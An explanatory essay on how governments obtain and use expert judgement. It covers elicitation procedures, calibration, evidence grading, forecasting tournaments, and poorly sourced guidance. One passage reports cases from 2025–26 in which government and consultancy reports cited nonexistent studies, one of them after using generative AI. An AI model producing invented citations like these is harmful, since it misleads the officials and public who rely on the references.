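# Expert Advice to Governments: Its Failings and How to Use Expert Judgement Well

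## What governments ask of experts, and what critics object to

Expert advice to governments is the information and opinion that ministers, regulators and public agencies get from people with specialist knowledge. It covers questions such as how fast a disease will spread, what a new kind of power station will cost, and whether a foreign state has weapons it denies having. Some of this advice only passes on established knowledge that an official could look up. Much of it concerns things nobody has measured, so the adviser gives an expert judgement, which is an estimate, prediction or opinion offered where data alone do not settle the question.

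Psychologists, decision analysts and risk researchers have studied expert judgement since the mid-twentieth century, and many are critical of what they have found. In 2015 the conservation scientists William Sutherland, of the University of Cambridge, and Mark Burgman, of the University of Melbourne, brought this criticism to a wide audience in a short article in *Nature*, "Use experts wisely".

### Why governments ask, and whom

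Officials usually turn to experts because they can't collect the information they need. In *Trusting Judgements* (2015), a book for people in government, regulation and business, Burgman attributes this to limited time and money and the urgency of many decisions. Sometimes more time would not help much. In *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment* (2011), Burgman, Carr and colleagues point to unique circumstances and to new situations in which someone has to extrapolate from old ones.

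M. Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, has formally questioned experts on subjects from climate change to the cost of small nuclear reactors, and he is strict about when to do it. In his lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he compares the time left before the decision with the time the missing research would take. If the decision comes first, expert judgement can help, but it does not replace the research. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) adds that questioning experts properly takes a lot of work and starts from the best studies available.

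Governments get these judgements in roughly three ways. An official can phone a trusted individual, which is quick. A department can appoint a committee, which is slower but looks more respectable. Or it can commission a formal expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or ranges.

Governments mostly choose individual experts and committees by reputation. In *What leads experts astray?*, a chapter of the same book, Burgman describes how governments look at qualifications, track record, professional standing and experience, and how experts then suggest other experts, who suggest more. He thinks this works well for finding surgeons or bridge builders, who learn their skills by repetition and whose results anyone can inspect. For hard judgements in unpredictable settings, he says, drawing names out of a hat would often work just as well.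 Burgman and Carr's review found that legislation often calls for advisory panels but rarely defines expertise or specifies who should sit on them.

A formal elicitation is a more laborious affair. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, break it into seven steps. The organisers

1. work out what kind of uncertainty they face,
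2. settle the scope and format,
3. select the experts,
4. design the protocol,
5. prepare the session,
6. put the questions, and
7. report the answers, combining them if that makes sense.

One example concerns how *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, spreads between chicken carcasses in Dutch processing plants. The researchers had a model of the process but no experimental data for its coefficients, and the experts did not know enough to estimate them either. So the organisers asked about quantities the experts did know something about, and worked backwards from the answers to the coefficients.

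In return for this effort, a government gets a record that outsiders can examine and a procedure that they could repeat. Knol and colleagues still call the result a temporary summary of limited knowledge, for policy to use until someone does more research. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which tries to set standards for judging medical treatments and technologies, reports a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method in these procedures.

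### Estimates, predictions and advice

In the book's closing chapter, *Tips to get the best out of experts*, Burgman's first rule for decision-makers is to be clear about whether they want an estimate of a fact, a prediction, or advice on what to do. People often confuse the three.

Suppose foot and mouth disease breaks out among cattle. A minister might ask how many animals in the district have the disease today, which calls for an estimate of a true number that nobody has counted. The minister might ask whether the disease will reach the next district by the end of the month, which calls for a prediction that everyone can check when the month ends. Or the minister might ask whether to slaughter every herd within ten miles. Facts about the disease alone cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on how much the government cares about farmers' incomes, export markets and the animals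 themselves.

A vet may know a great deal about the disease but have no special standing on those matters. In *Experts Only*, a University of Cambridge news item about the *Nature* article, Burgman says that giving advice "assumes the expert shares the same values and objectives as the decision makers". Burgman would limit experts to making estimates and predictions and assessing the evidence.

Even a request for a simple estimate can be ambiguous. Sutherland's example in the same piece is the question "How many diseased animals are there in the area?" One expert will count only animals that are infectious now, another will include those that have recovered, and a third will add a guess at the number of undetected cases. They could give the minister three different numbers even if they agreed on every fact about the outbreak.

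Facts and values cannot be separated perfectly, as Burgman and colleagues conceded in 2011. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues go further in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), arguing that no decision is purely "evidence-based", because every decision also involves a view about what to aim for and what to give up. Burgman's book deliberately covers only the easy part of the problem, well-defined facts that exist now or will exist later. Ministers must also deal with the rest, including political considerations and uncertainties that no expert has examined, and they may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about getting the best average result.

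### A drive to the airport

Most proposals for improving expert advice rely on a few technical ideas, and an example from Morgan's slides illustrates them all. Someone asks a colleague who has driven to the airport at midday many times how long the drive will take if he leaves now, in normal traffic.

Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who start from a best guess tend not to move far enough away from it. The colleague says the drive takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight, so he raises the maximum to 65. For the minimum, he works out that 30 miles at 60 miles an hour takes half an hour, but he sometimes drives a little faster, so he says between 25 and 30 minutes. Morgan then asks for probabilities, and the colleague gives a 98% chance that the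 drive takes less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it takes more than 40.

These answers already contain a probability range. A 65% chance of more than 40 minutes leaves a 35% chance of 40 or less. Take that 35% from the 98%, and the colleague has put a 63% chance on a drive of between 40 and 60 minutes. With a few more questions Morgan could find a wider range to which the colleague gives a 90% chance. That would be a 90% interval: a range that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. (It is worth noticing how poor the first answer was. A man who knew the road well had left out the day he missed his plane.)

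One drive is not enough to tell whether the colleague estimates well. But suppose he gives a 90% interval before each of a hundred drives. If about 90 of the drives fall inside their intervals, he has good calibration, which means that his stated probabilities match how often he turns out to be right. If only 60 do, he is overconfident and his intervals are too narrow. He could fix this by always answering "between five minutes and five hours", but that answer would be too vague to help anyone plan. So a useful expert also needs informativeness, which is how narrow or concentrated the stated uncertainty is.

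Now suppose Morgan asks three colleagues, whose best estimates are 40, 45 and 56 minutes. Combining these into a single answer is called aggregation. The simplest method is equal weighting, which counts every expert the same and here gives the average, 47 minutes. If the first colleague had estimated past drives much more accurately than the others, Morgan might count that answer twice, and the result would drop to about 45 minutes. This is a crude form of performance weighting, in which experts who do better on test questions count for more.

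### "Use experts wisely"

Sutherland and Burgman argue that governments hold experts to a lower standard than they hold data. "Policy makers use expert evidence as though it were data," they write in a passage that the University of Cambridge quotes, and they conclude that policy makers should check it the same way. Officials can ask about a survey's sample, method and margin of error, but when an eminent professor gives them a number, they tend to ask about the professor rather than about how the professor reached it.

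They think this is a mistake because of what research has found about experts. They say that an expert's judgement shifts with personal values, mood and what the expert stands to gain or lose, and that experts greatly overestimate their own objectivity and the reliability of their peers. They also say that highly regarded experts routinely make no better judgements than novices. This is a stronger claim than Burgman and colleagues made four years earlier, when they judged that experts generally estimate facts better than lay people do, so long as they stay within their own area.

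Burgman gave examples of expert failure in the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*, an article about the book and the *Nature* piece. The most famous in Australia is the introduction of the cane toad. Beetle larvae were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane, and government scientists had heard that a large American toad controlled the beetles in Puerto Rico. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the entomologist Reginald Mungomery brought toads from Hawaii in June 1935, and by August 2,400 of their offspring were loose near Cairns. Nobody had studied what the toads might do to the environment or established that they would eat the beetles. The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, and their poison has killed native predators across northern Australia ever since.

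The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that the toads' release had the support of a published scientific paper, international peer review, the country's main science body, the Queensland government and the prime minister. The one public opponent was Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, who warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias". Froggatt persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases, but the prime minister lifted the ban in 1936 under pressure from Queensland and the newspapers.

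This makes the toad an awkward example of expert failure. Wintle and colleagues, in Sutherland's own later collection, object to calling it that, because an expert saw the danger and politicians ignored him. But most of the experts were wrong, and they had more impressive endorsements, so an official choosing between them by reputation would have approved the toads.

Burgman's other well-known case is the conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, which the United States used to justify its invasion. This was an estimate in the terms set out above, because the weapons either existed or did not. The presidential WMD Commission (2005) told President George W. Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, the commission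 also found that American intelligence on other weapons programmes, such as those of North Korea and Iran, was not much better.

As a remedy, Sutherland and Burgman offer eight recommendations:

1. Use groups, because a group questioned in a structured way gets closer to the truth than the best-regarded person in the room.
2. Choose the members carefully and keep them to their specialities, because expertise does not travel well even to neighbouring subjects.
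3. Do not be starstruck, since age, qualifications and years of experience do not show who predicts well.
4. Avoid homogeneity, and mix people with different backgrounds and opinions.
5. Do not let forceful members bully the rest, because less self-assured people draw their information from a wider range of sources.
6. Weight opinions, so that people who have done well on similar questions count for more.
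7. Train experts in making estimates and in stating how sure they are.
8. Give experts feedback on how their earlier judgements turned out.

They also want better questions, which require experts to give upper and lower bounds and a degree of confidence, and to consider other explanations. Burgman told his university that anyone who neglects such tools in public policy, health and safety, security or biosecurity is "being professionally negligent". A published reply, *Policy advice*, called the pair's view of how evidence reaches policy "naive at best".

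### Three criticisms

Underneath the recommendations lie three separate complaints about expert advice, and a government could be guilty of any one of them without the others.

Critics say the advice is poorly sourced. Sutherland and Burgman want independent evidence to back up experts' estimates, and Wintle and colleagues complain in their chapter that organisers often fail to make expert judgement as transparent and reproducible as other empirical data. A minister may be unable to tell whether a figure came from a measurement, somebody else's report or a guess.

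Critics say experts are overconfident. In their view, advisers give ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are too extreme, often with good intentions, and officials then plan for too small a range of outcomes.

Critics also say that experts present values as facts. An ecologist who wants to protect a species might slightly overstate its risk of extinction, to be safe, while a colleague who doesn't want to delay a development might slightly understate it. Wintle and colleagues think that vague wording makes this easy. The minister then sees a scientific disagreement about extinction, although part of the disagreement is about whether to build.

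## What the advice is based on: sources, citations and missing evidence

Poor sourcing is the easiest of the three complaints to check. Anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists and supports the claim, or search for the studies an adviser left out. Researchers have done this mostly in medicine and conservation, and they have found poor sourcing in both.

### Advice from memory

An expert phoned by an official will usually answer from memory. As Wintle and colleagues explain in Sutherland's collection, people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, and they look for information that confirms what they already believe. A geneticist and a demographer may use different evidence to explain the decline of the same species. Baddeley (2017), in *Experts in policy land*, adds that experts check for mistakes more carefully when a result conflicts with their opinions. So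 an adviser can cite selectively without being dishonest, because they have forgotten the conflicting studies or judged them flawed.

Experts can also give poor advice when they have time to write and access to the published research. In 1992 Antman and colleagues compared thirty years of expert advice on treating heart attacks with the evidence available when it was given. They collected the randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and pooled the results in order of publication, adding one trial at a time. This showed them the year by which the combined trials had shown that a drug worked. They then looked up what experts were recommending in review articles and textbooks.

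Pooling trials matters because a single trial is often too small to show whether a treatment works. Suppose 40 of 500 patients who get a drug die, compared with 50 of 500 who don't get it. Chance could easily produce that gap. If ten such trials give the same result, the totals are 400 deaths against 500, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. An expert who read the trials one by one could dismiss all ten as inconclusive.

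*Exposing the dangers to patients of medical reviews and textbooks that ignore scientific principles* (Rennie and Chalmers, 2009) describes what Antman's team found. Drugs that dissolve blood clots could have been shown to work 13 years before more than half the experts recommended them, even for specific cases. For drugs that stop clots from forming, the delay was ten years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did nothing to prevent deaths or might have caused them. *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated manuals" when Chalmers told a House of Lords committee about one textbook's outdated advice.

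The comparison is slightly unfair to the earliest authors, because the trials of the clot-preventing drugs were conclusive by 1976, and only that year did a social scientist name the technique of pooling trial results "meta-analysis". But a meta-analysis of those drugs appeared in 1980, and most reviewers took another six years to recommend them for routine use.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments. For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations*, Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) asked WHO's department directors or their delegates how they produced recommendations. They analysed 17 interviews from 16 departments, which together issued close to 180 reports with recommendations a year. The departments almost always convened a group of experts. Only a few directors mentioned commissioning a systematic review, which is a search for all the studies on a question using rules set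 in advance, and only one reported grading the quality of the evidence. Several could think of no harm that might come from following their recommendations, and one said, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations were made by the top experts."

Oxman and colleagues also read four WHO treatment guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. They chose treatment guidelines because trials were more likely to exist for treatments than for other topics. Three of the four had no section on methods, and none linked its recommendations explicitly to evidence. WHO had approved stricter rules in 2003, and some of this work began before the rules came out. But no director reported using them, and only two planned to.

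### Guidance that cites guidance

A builder who finds protected newts on a site has to act, and both the ecologist advising the builder and the council will probably consult a guidance document. Downey, Bretagnolle and colleagues (2022) examined 301 such documents from the United Kingdom and Ireland in *Principles for the production of evidence-based guidance for conservation actions*.

| What the document contained | Documents | Share of 301 |
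|---|---|---|
| Any references or sources | 87 | 29% |
| At least one study testing a recommended action | 28 | 9% |
| Some indication of how reliable the advice was | 17 | 5.6% |
| An account of how the authors searched for evidence | 4 | 1.3% |

Seventy-one of the documents came from the UK government's website, and none of them had references. Another 56 documents were behind paywalls, and Downey and colleagues accept that these may have been better.

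Advice without a reference may still be right, since the author may have known of good studies and not cited them. Hunter, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021) therefore traced references back to their origins in *Evidence shortfalls in the recommendations and guidance underpinning ecological mitigation*. They found 446 recommended measures for protecting wildlife in 50 applications to build housing in south-east England. The ecologists who recommended these measures had justified 56% of them by citing published guidance. That guidance cited 272 texts, of which only 8.8% reported tests of whether a measure worked. The most common kind of text, about a third of the total, was other guidance. The documents on bats also cited one another, as did those on reptiles and amphibians, so a reader following the references could return to the first document without reaching a study.

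One measure that spread this way was "destructive search", which means stripping vegetation and topsoil to find any animals still on the site. Eighteen of the ecologists' reports recommended it. Hunter and colleagues found no empirical evidence for it. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, had suggested in guidance that the practice might do harm, but later withdrew that guidance.

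They also looked up the measures, apart from those for reptiles, in Conservation Evidence, a database that summarises tests of conservation actions. The database listed 13 of the 52 different measures as beneficial or likely to be beneficial. It had no assessment or no evidence for another 30, so better citation alone would not have fixed the advice.

There are some signs of improvement in conservation. *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (Christie, 2026) reports that references to evidence-based practice in job adverts have risen quickly since 2002, though they still appear in only 2% to 6% of adverts. Job adverts are weak evidence of what people do at work, and Christie warns of "evidence-washing", in which organisations claim to use evidence but make decisions as they did before.

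### References to studies that do not exist

The newt guidance cited real documents, but since 2025 journalists and academics have caught several governments and their consultants citing studies that do not exist, an error that generative AI makes easily.

In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not appear to exist. An epidemiologist named as an author of one of them said that the paper was not real. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected version.

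In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it for a review of automated penalties in the welfare system. The review had cited papers that do not exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that does not contain it. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI.

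Officials in both countries offered the reassurance that the corrections left the substance unchanged. This is an awkward admission, because conclusions that stay the same when their sources are removed cannot have depended much on those sources.

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health-care report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to fake studies. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five cases in which such citations embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations, which appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none.

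People caught these examples by chance, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. They do show that a long list of references is no longer much evidence that anyone has read the sources.

### Searching for evidence and grading it

A systematic review replaces the expert's memory with a search that other people can repeat. Before they start, the reviewers write down the question and the rules for including studies. They search several databases and record the search terms and dates. Two people usually decide separately which studies qualify. The reviewers then judge how well the researchers carried out each study, pool the results if the studies are similar enough, and report what they excluded and why.

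They also need to say how far anyone should trust the answer. WHO and many other health bodies do this with GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. As WHO explains, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five problems:

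- weaknesses in how researchers designed or ran the studies,
- results that disagree with one another,
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question,
- too little data to give a precise answer, and
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

Suppose three randomised trials find that a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers start by rating the evidence as high. But all the patients were under 60 and the minister wants to treat people over 80, so the reviewers lower the rating to moderate. The trials were also small, and their results are consistent with anything from a large benefit to none, so the reviewers lower the rating again to low.

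GRADE separates this rating from the strength of the recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and what patients care about. A panel can make a strong recommendation, which nearly everyone should follow, or a conditional one, which depends more on circumstances.

After the 2007 criticism, WHO adopted GRADE and set up a Guidelines Review Committee, which checks each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication. Under a handbook from WHO (2010), the committee must approve every publication that contains WHO recommendations.

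*World Health Organization Guideline Development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. The average score rose from 30.7% to 68.3% for rigour, and from 20.9% to 73.6% for handling funding and conflicts of interest. The assessors knew which guidelines were new, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the committee. Still, many of the older guidelines contained almost no description of their methods, whereas the newer ones described theirs, a difference that is hard to attribute to generous marking.

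Some departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report". One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". Sinclair and colleagues scored three documents that had not gone through the process and found them about as poor as the old guidelines.

Grading evidence hasn't stopped panels from giving firm advice when the evidence is weak or missing. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) counted 289 strong recommendations in WHO guidelines that used GRADE, of which 160 (55.5%) were based on evidence that warranted only low or very low confidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in one country's national guidelines were based on weak evidence or no studies.

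Some of these strong recommendations may be reasonable. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes five situations that can justify them, in which the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Emergencies are one plausible reason. In the national guidelines, several of the worst mismatches between the strength of a recommendation and its evidence concerned patients who were deteriorating or bleeding heavily during surgery. But it is hard to believe that more than half of all strong recommendations are exceptions. The grades at least let readers see the mismatch, which was impossible with the guidelines that Oxman and colleagues read.

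### Listing the options and recording the sources

Even a perfect review covers only the options that somebody thought to ask about. Solution scanning is meant to fix this by listing every possible action before anyone judges them. The organisers collect suggestions from researchers, practitioners and published work, and keep the unfashionable ones. They look up the evidence for each action only after this list is made.

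For newts on a building site, the list of options might include moving them, fencing them off, digging new ponds, or building somewhere else. Of the reports Hunter and colleagues read that mentioned newts, about 77% recommended moving them. With a full list, the ecologist would at least have to explain why moving them is better than the alternatives.

Organisers can do much of this work before a minister asks. Conservation Evidence reported in 2026 that its database covered 4,120 actions and summarised 9,550 studies. Someone with a new problem can start from that list of actions and add to it.

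The last remedy is to record where every claim comes from. Downey and colleagues want guidance to include the type and source of its evidence, the date of the search and any conflicts of interest, and they suggest repeating the search every five years. Each claim could have its own line in a table, showing whether it comes from a measurement, a study, another document or somebody's experience. Someone other than the author should then open each source and check that it supports the claim. This would expose an invented study and show when one guidance document was merely repeating another.

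### When time is short or there are no studies

Officials can fairly reply that reviews are slow. One WHO director told Oxman and colleagues, "You can't develop a guideline in less than a year", and another thought ten months was too short. Such delays are a serious problem in an outbreak, but they hardly excuse the textbook authors, who were 13 years late.

A rapid review saves time by cutting steps. The reviewers might search fewer databases, look only at recent years, or have one person choose the studies where a full review would use two. Gartlehner and colleagues tested single-person screening in a randomised trial published in 2020. People who screened abstracts alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%.

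How much the missing studies matter depends on their results. If these agree with the rest of the evidence, the conclusion holds, but when reviewers are looking for a rare side effect, one missed study could change the answer. For a minister who must decide in a fortnight, a rapid review with its shortcuts written down should still usually be better than the realistic alternative, a phone call to someone relying on memory.

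The other reply, that some questions have no studies, is harder to answer. For *Going into the black box*, Ingold, Gomez and colleagues (2024) sat in on 16 meetings and interviewed 13 participants as WHO updated its guidelines on HIV testing. The reviewers had concentrated on whether each approach worked. The panel also cared a great deal about cost, feasibility and what patients wanted, but the reviewers had found little or nothing on these. So the members relied partly on their own judgement, although sixteen years earlier WHO had first approved rules to make its recommendations depend less on expert opinion.

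Some of that gap was avoidable. One review missed much of the evidence on costs and preferences because its search filter was too narrow. Half of those interviewed thought it was too restrictive to favour randomised trials, as GRADE does, because a trial may show that a test works without showing why people refuse to take it.

Where evidence is scarce, advisers can still sort what they have. Baddeley describes a scheme for this that the UK's Hazardous Substances Advisory Committee devised for new chemicals and materials whose long-term effects are unknown. It covers experiments, field observations, computer models and even anecdotes, which count for more when several sources corroborate them. Advisers can also record an expert's own estimate alongside this evidence, as long as they label it as an estimate.

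## How accurate experts are, and how sure they are

When an adviser has no study to cite and offers a personal estimate, the minister has to decide how far to trust it. Seeing how one estimate turned out doesn't help much. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. So researchers who want to know how good experts are collect many forecasts and score them against what happened.

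### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of probability forecasts with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. It ranges from 0, for someone who is certain and right every time, to 1, for someone who is certain and wrong every time. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

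Suppose two vets, Clarke and Dunn, forecast whether foot-and-mouth disease will reach each of five districts. They agree about every district and turn out to be right about four of the five. Clarke is always certain and says either 100% or 0%. Dunn says 80% where she expects the disease and 20% elsewhere.

| Forecaster | Squared error on each correct forecast (four of them) | Squared error on the wrong forecast | Brier score |
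|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, always certain | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Dunn, 80% sure | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Dunn, if she had been only 60% sure | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Dunn knew no more than Clarke, but she scores better because she was right 80% of the time and gave her confidence as 80%. If she had been too cautious and given probabilities of 60% and 40%, she would have scored as badly as he did.

Forecasters need both calibration and discrimination to score well. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

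Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some sets are easier than others. Anyone can get a near-perfect score by predicting that Iceland will not build a nuclear bomb. A better test is to compare experts with other people who answered the same questions, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most of the forecasts looked one to five years ahead. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their specialities, so Tetlock could compare specialists with experts from other fields. He also compared them with simple extrapolation, which assumes that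 events will keep happening as often as they have in the past.

Specialists struggled to forecast more accurately than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. Mandel and Barnes (2014) report in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that the specialists did better than undergraduates, but that the more sophisticated statistical models far outperformed even the best of them. The specialists were also overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

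Tetlock found that experts who borrowed from many ideas and kept saying "on the other hand" made better forecasts than those who explained events by a single idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse. He called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek poet's line that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing.

Tetlock rejects the popular reading of his book, that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues say that the book did not show this and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt experts who opposed leaving.

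The findings in Tetlock's book are still uncomfortable for governments. If a specialist on Russia forecasts Russian politics only about as well as a specialist on Brazil does, a ministry that wants a forecast gains little by searching for the world's leading authority on Russia. Tetlock thinks political experts are much better at posing good questions and imagining possible futures than at forecasting.

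### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The 2005 book had no data on forecasts much beyond five years. But Tetlock had also asked a few people in 1988 and 1997 to make forecasts 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score their answers. He had chosen subjects that change slowly. An expert in 1997 might have known which countries were working towards a nuclear bomb, even though nobody could have known who would be the American president in 2022.

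In both years he asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Three countries on his lists did: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which tested one in 2006. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Nine of the 40 possible changes happened, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

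On nuclear weapons, the specialists had a better average Brier score than everyone else, 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so their better score did not come from predicting proliferation indiscriminately. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

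It is not clear why the two subjects differ. One plausible reason is that building a bomb takes centrifuges or reactors and years of work, which a specialist can follow, whereas a border may depend on how one political crisis turns out.

This study is weak evidence. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, which is far too coarse for unlikely events, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit all this and express surprise at having found anything worth publishing. Still, even a small success counts against the claim, made by some people, that long-range political forecasting is impossible.

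### Political scientists, social scientists and reputations

Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, asks political scientists how likely various events are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored their forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people. The experts gave these events a 45% chance on average, and 22% of them happened. The gap was wider in October 2024, at 44% against 11%.

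The average forecast scored 0.20, which beats always saying 50%. But someone who had said 22% every time would have done better, scoring about 0.17, though the comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew that figure in advance. Specialists in American politics were less pessimistic and more accurate than their colleagues, so expertise helped on this subject.

Little may be right to interpret the results as pessimism, since the experts who rated American democracy lowest also made the least accurate forecasts. But the surveys asked about too few good or neutral events to show whether political scientists overpredict only bad events or events in general. Tetlock says that people expect too much short-term change of any kind. Friedman found something similar among national security officials, who were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones.

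As a group, the political scientists were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter. Of the 16 given more than a 75% chance, 13 happened. Using the median forecast and correcting it for past pessimism lowered the score to 0.10, although a correction based on past events is bound to do well on those same events.

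In 2023 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, published the results of two tournaments in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts of social trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of simple statistical models or the combined guesses of members of the public. Teams with expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate, as were teams that used simple models and past data.

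People and models are more evenly matched at forecasting epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three earlier comparisons, one on influenza and two on Covid-19. People tended to predict the number of cases better than the models did. In the Covid-19 studies, they predicted deaths less well than a combination of models, perhaps because deaths follow cases by a few weeks, which gives a model more information to use. Counting only self-described experts did not change these results.

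Asking only the most respected experts is unlikely to avoid these problems. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and then put the questions to them. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. If experts who know one another's work cannot pick out the best judges, an official reading their CVs probably can't either.

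Experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts, but Mandel and Barnes found that senior Canadian intelligence analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts often give a range instead of a single probability, and researchers can score ranges too. If an expert is 98% sure that each range contains the true value, about 2% of the true values should fall outside their ranges. The share that actually does is called the "surprise index". Morgan charts this index for 21 studies covering more than 10,000 questions in total, and calls the overconfidence they show "ubiquitous".

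Experienced professionals tend to be overconfident even when they judge real problems in their own fields. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) describes an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 such judgements from 27 studies. The experts gave ranges that were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained it. But the amount of overconfidence varied a lot, and on some questions the experts' ranges were too wide.

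Even physicists, who can measure a constant repeatedly with instruments, have been too sure of their results. Morgan's slides show the recommended values for the speed of light since 1930, each with its margin of error. For more than two decades, the published ranges did not include the value that physicists accept today. The same thing happened with several other physical constants.

The pandemic was a harder test of experts' predictions. In April 2020 Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people to predict what four pandemic statistics would be at the end of the year. They also asked each person for a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

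| Figure for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Median expert estimate | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Lay people whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 20% |

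If people were well calibrated, every percentage in the last two columns would be about 75%. The experts' percentages were well below that, and the lay people's were far lower. The median lay person expected 250,000 infections, about a twenty-fifth of the eventual number. Lay people who scored well on a test of numerical skill did better than the rest but still much worse than the experts. A government that ignored the experts because they were overconfident, and followed public opinion instead, would have relied on ranges that were wrong much more often.

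Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or doctors, so the results may not apply to the people who advised ministers. The outcomes for infections and death rates are also estimates, since nobody counted every infection.

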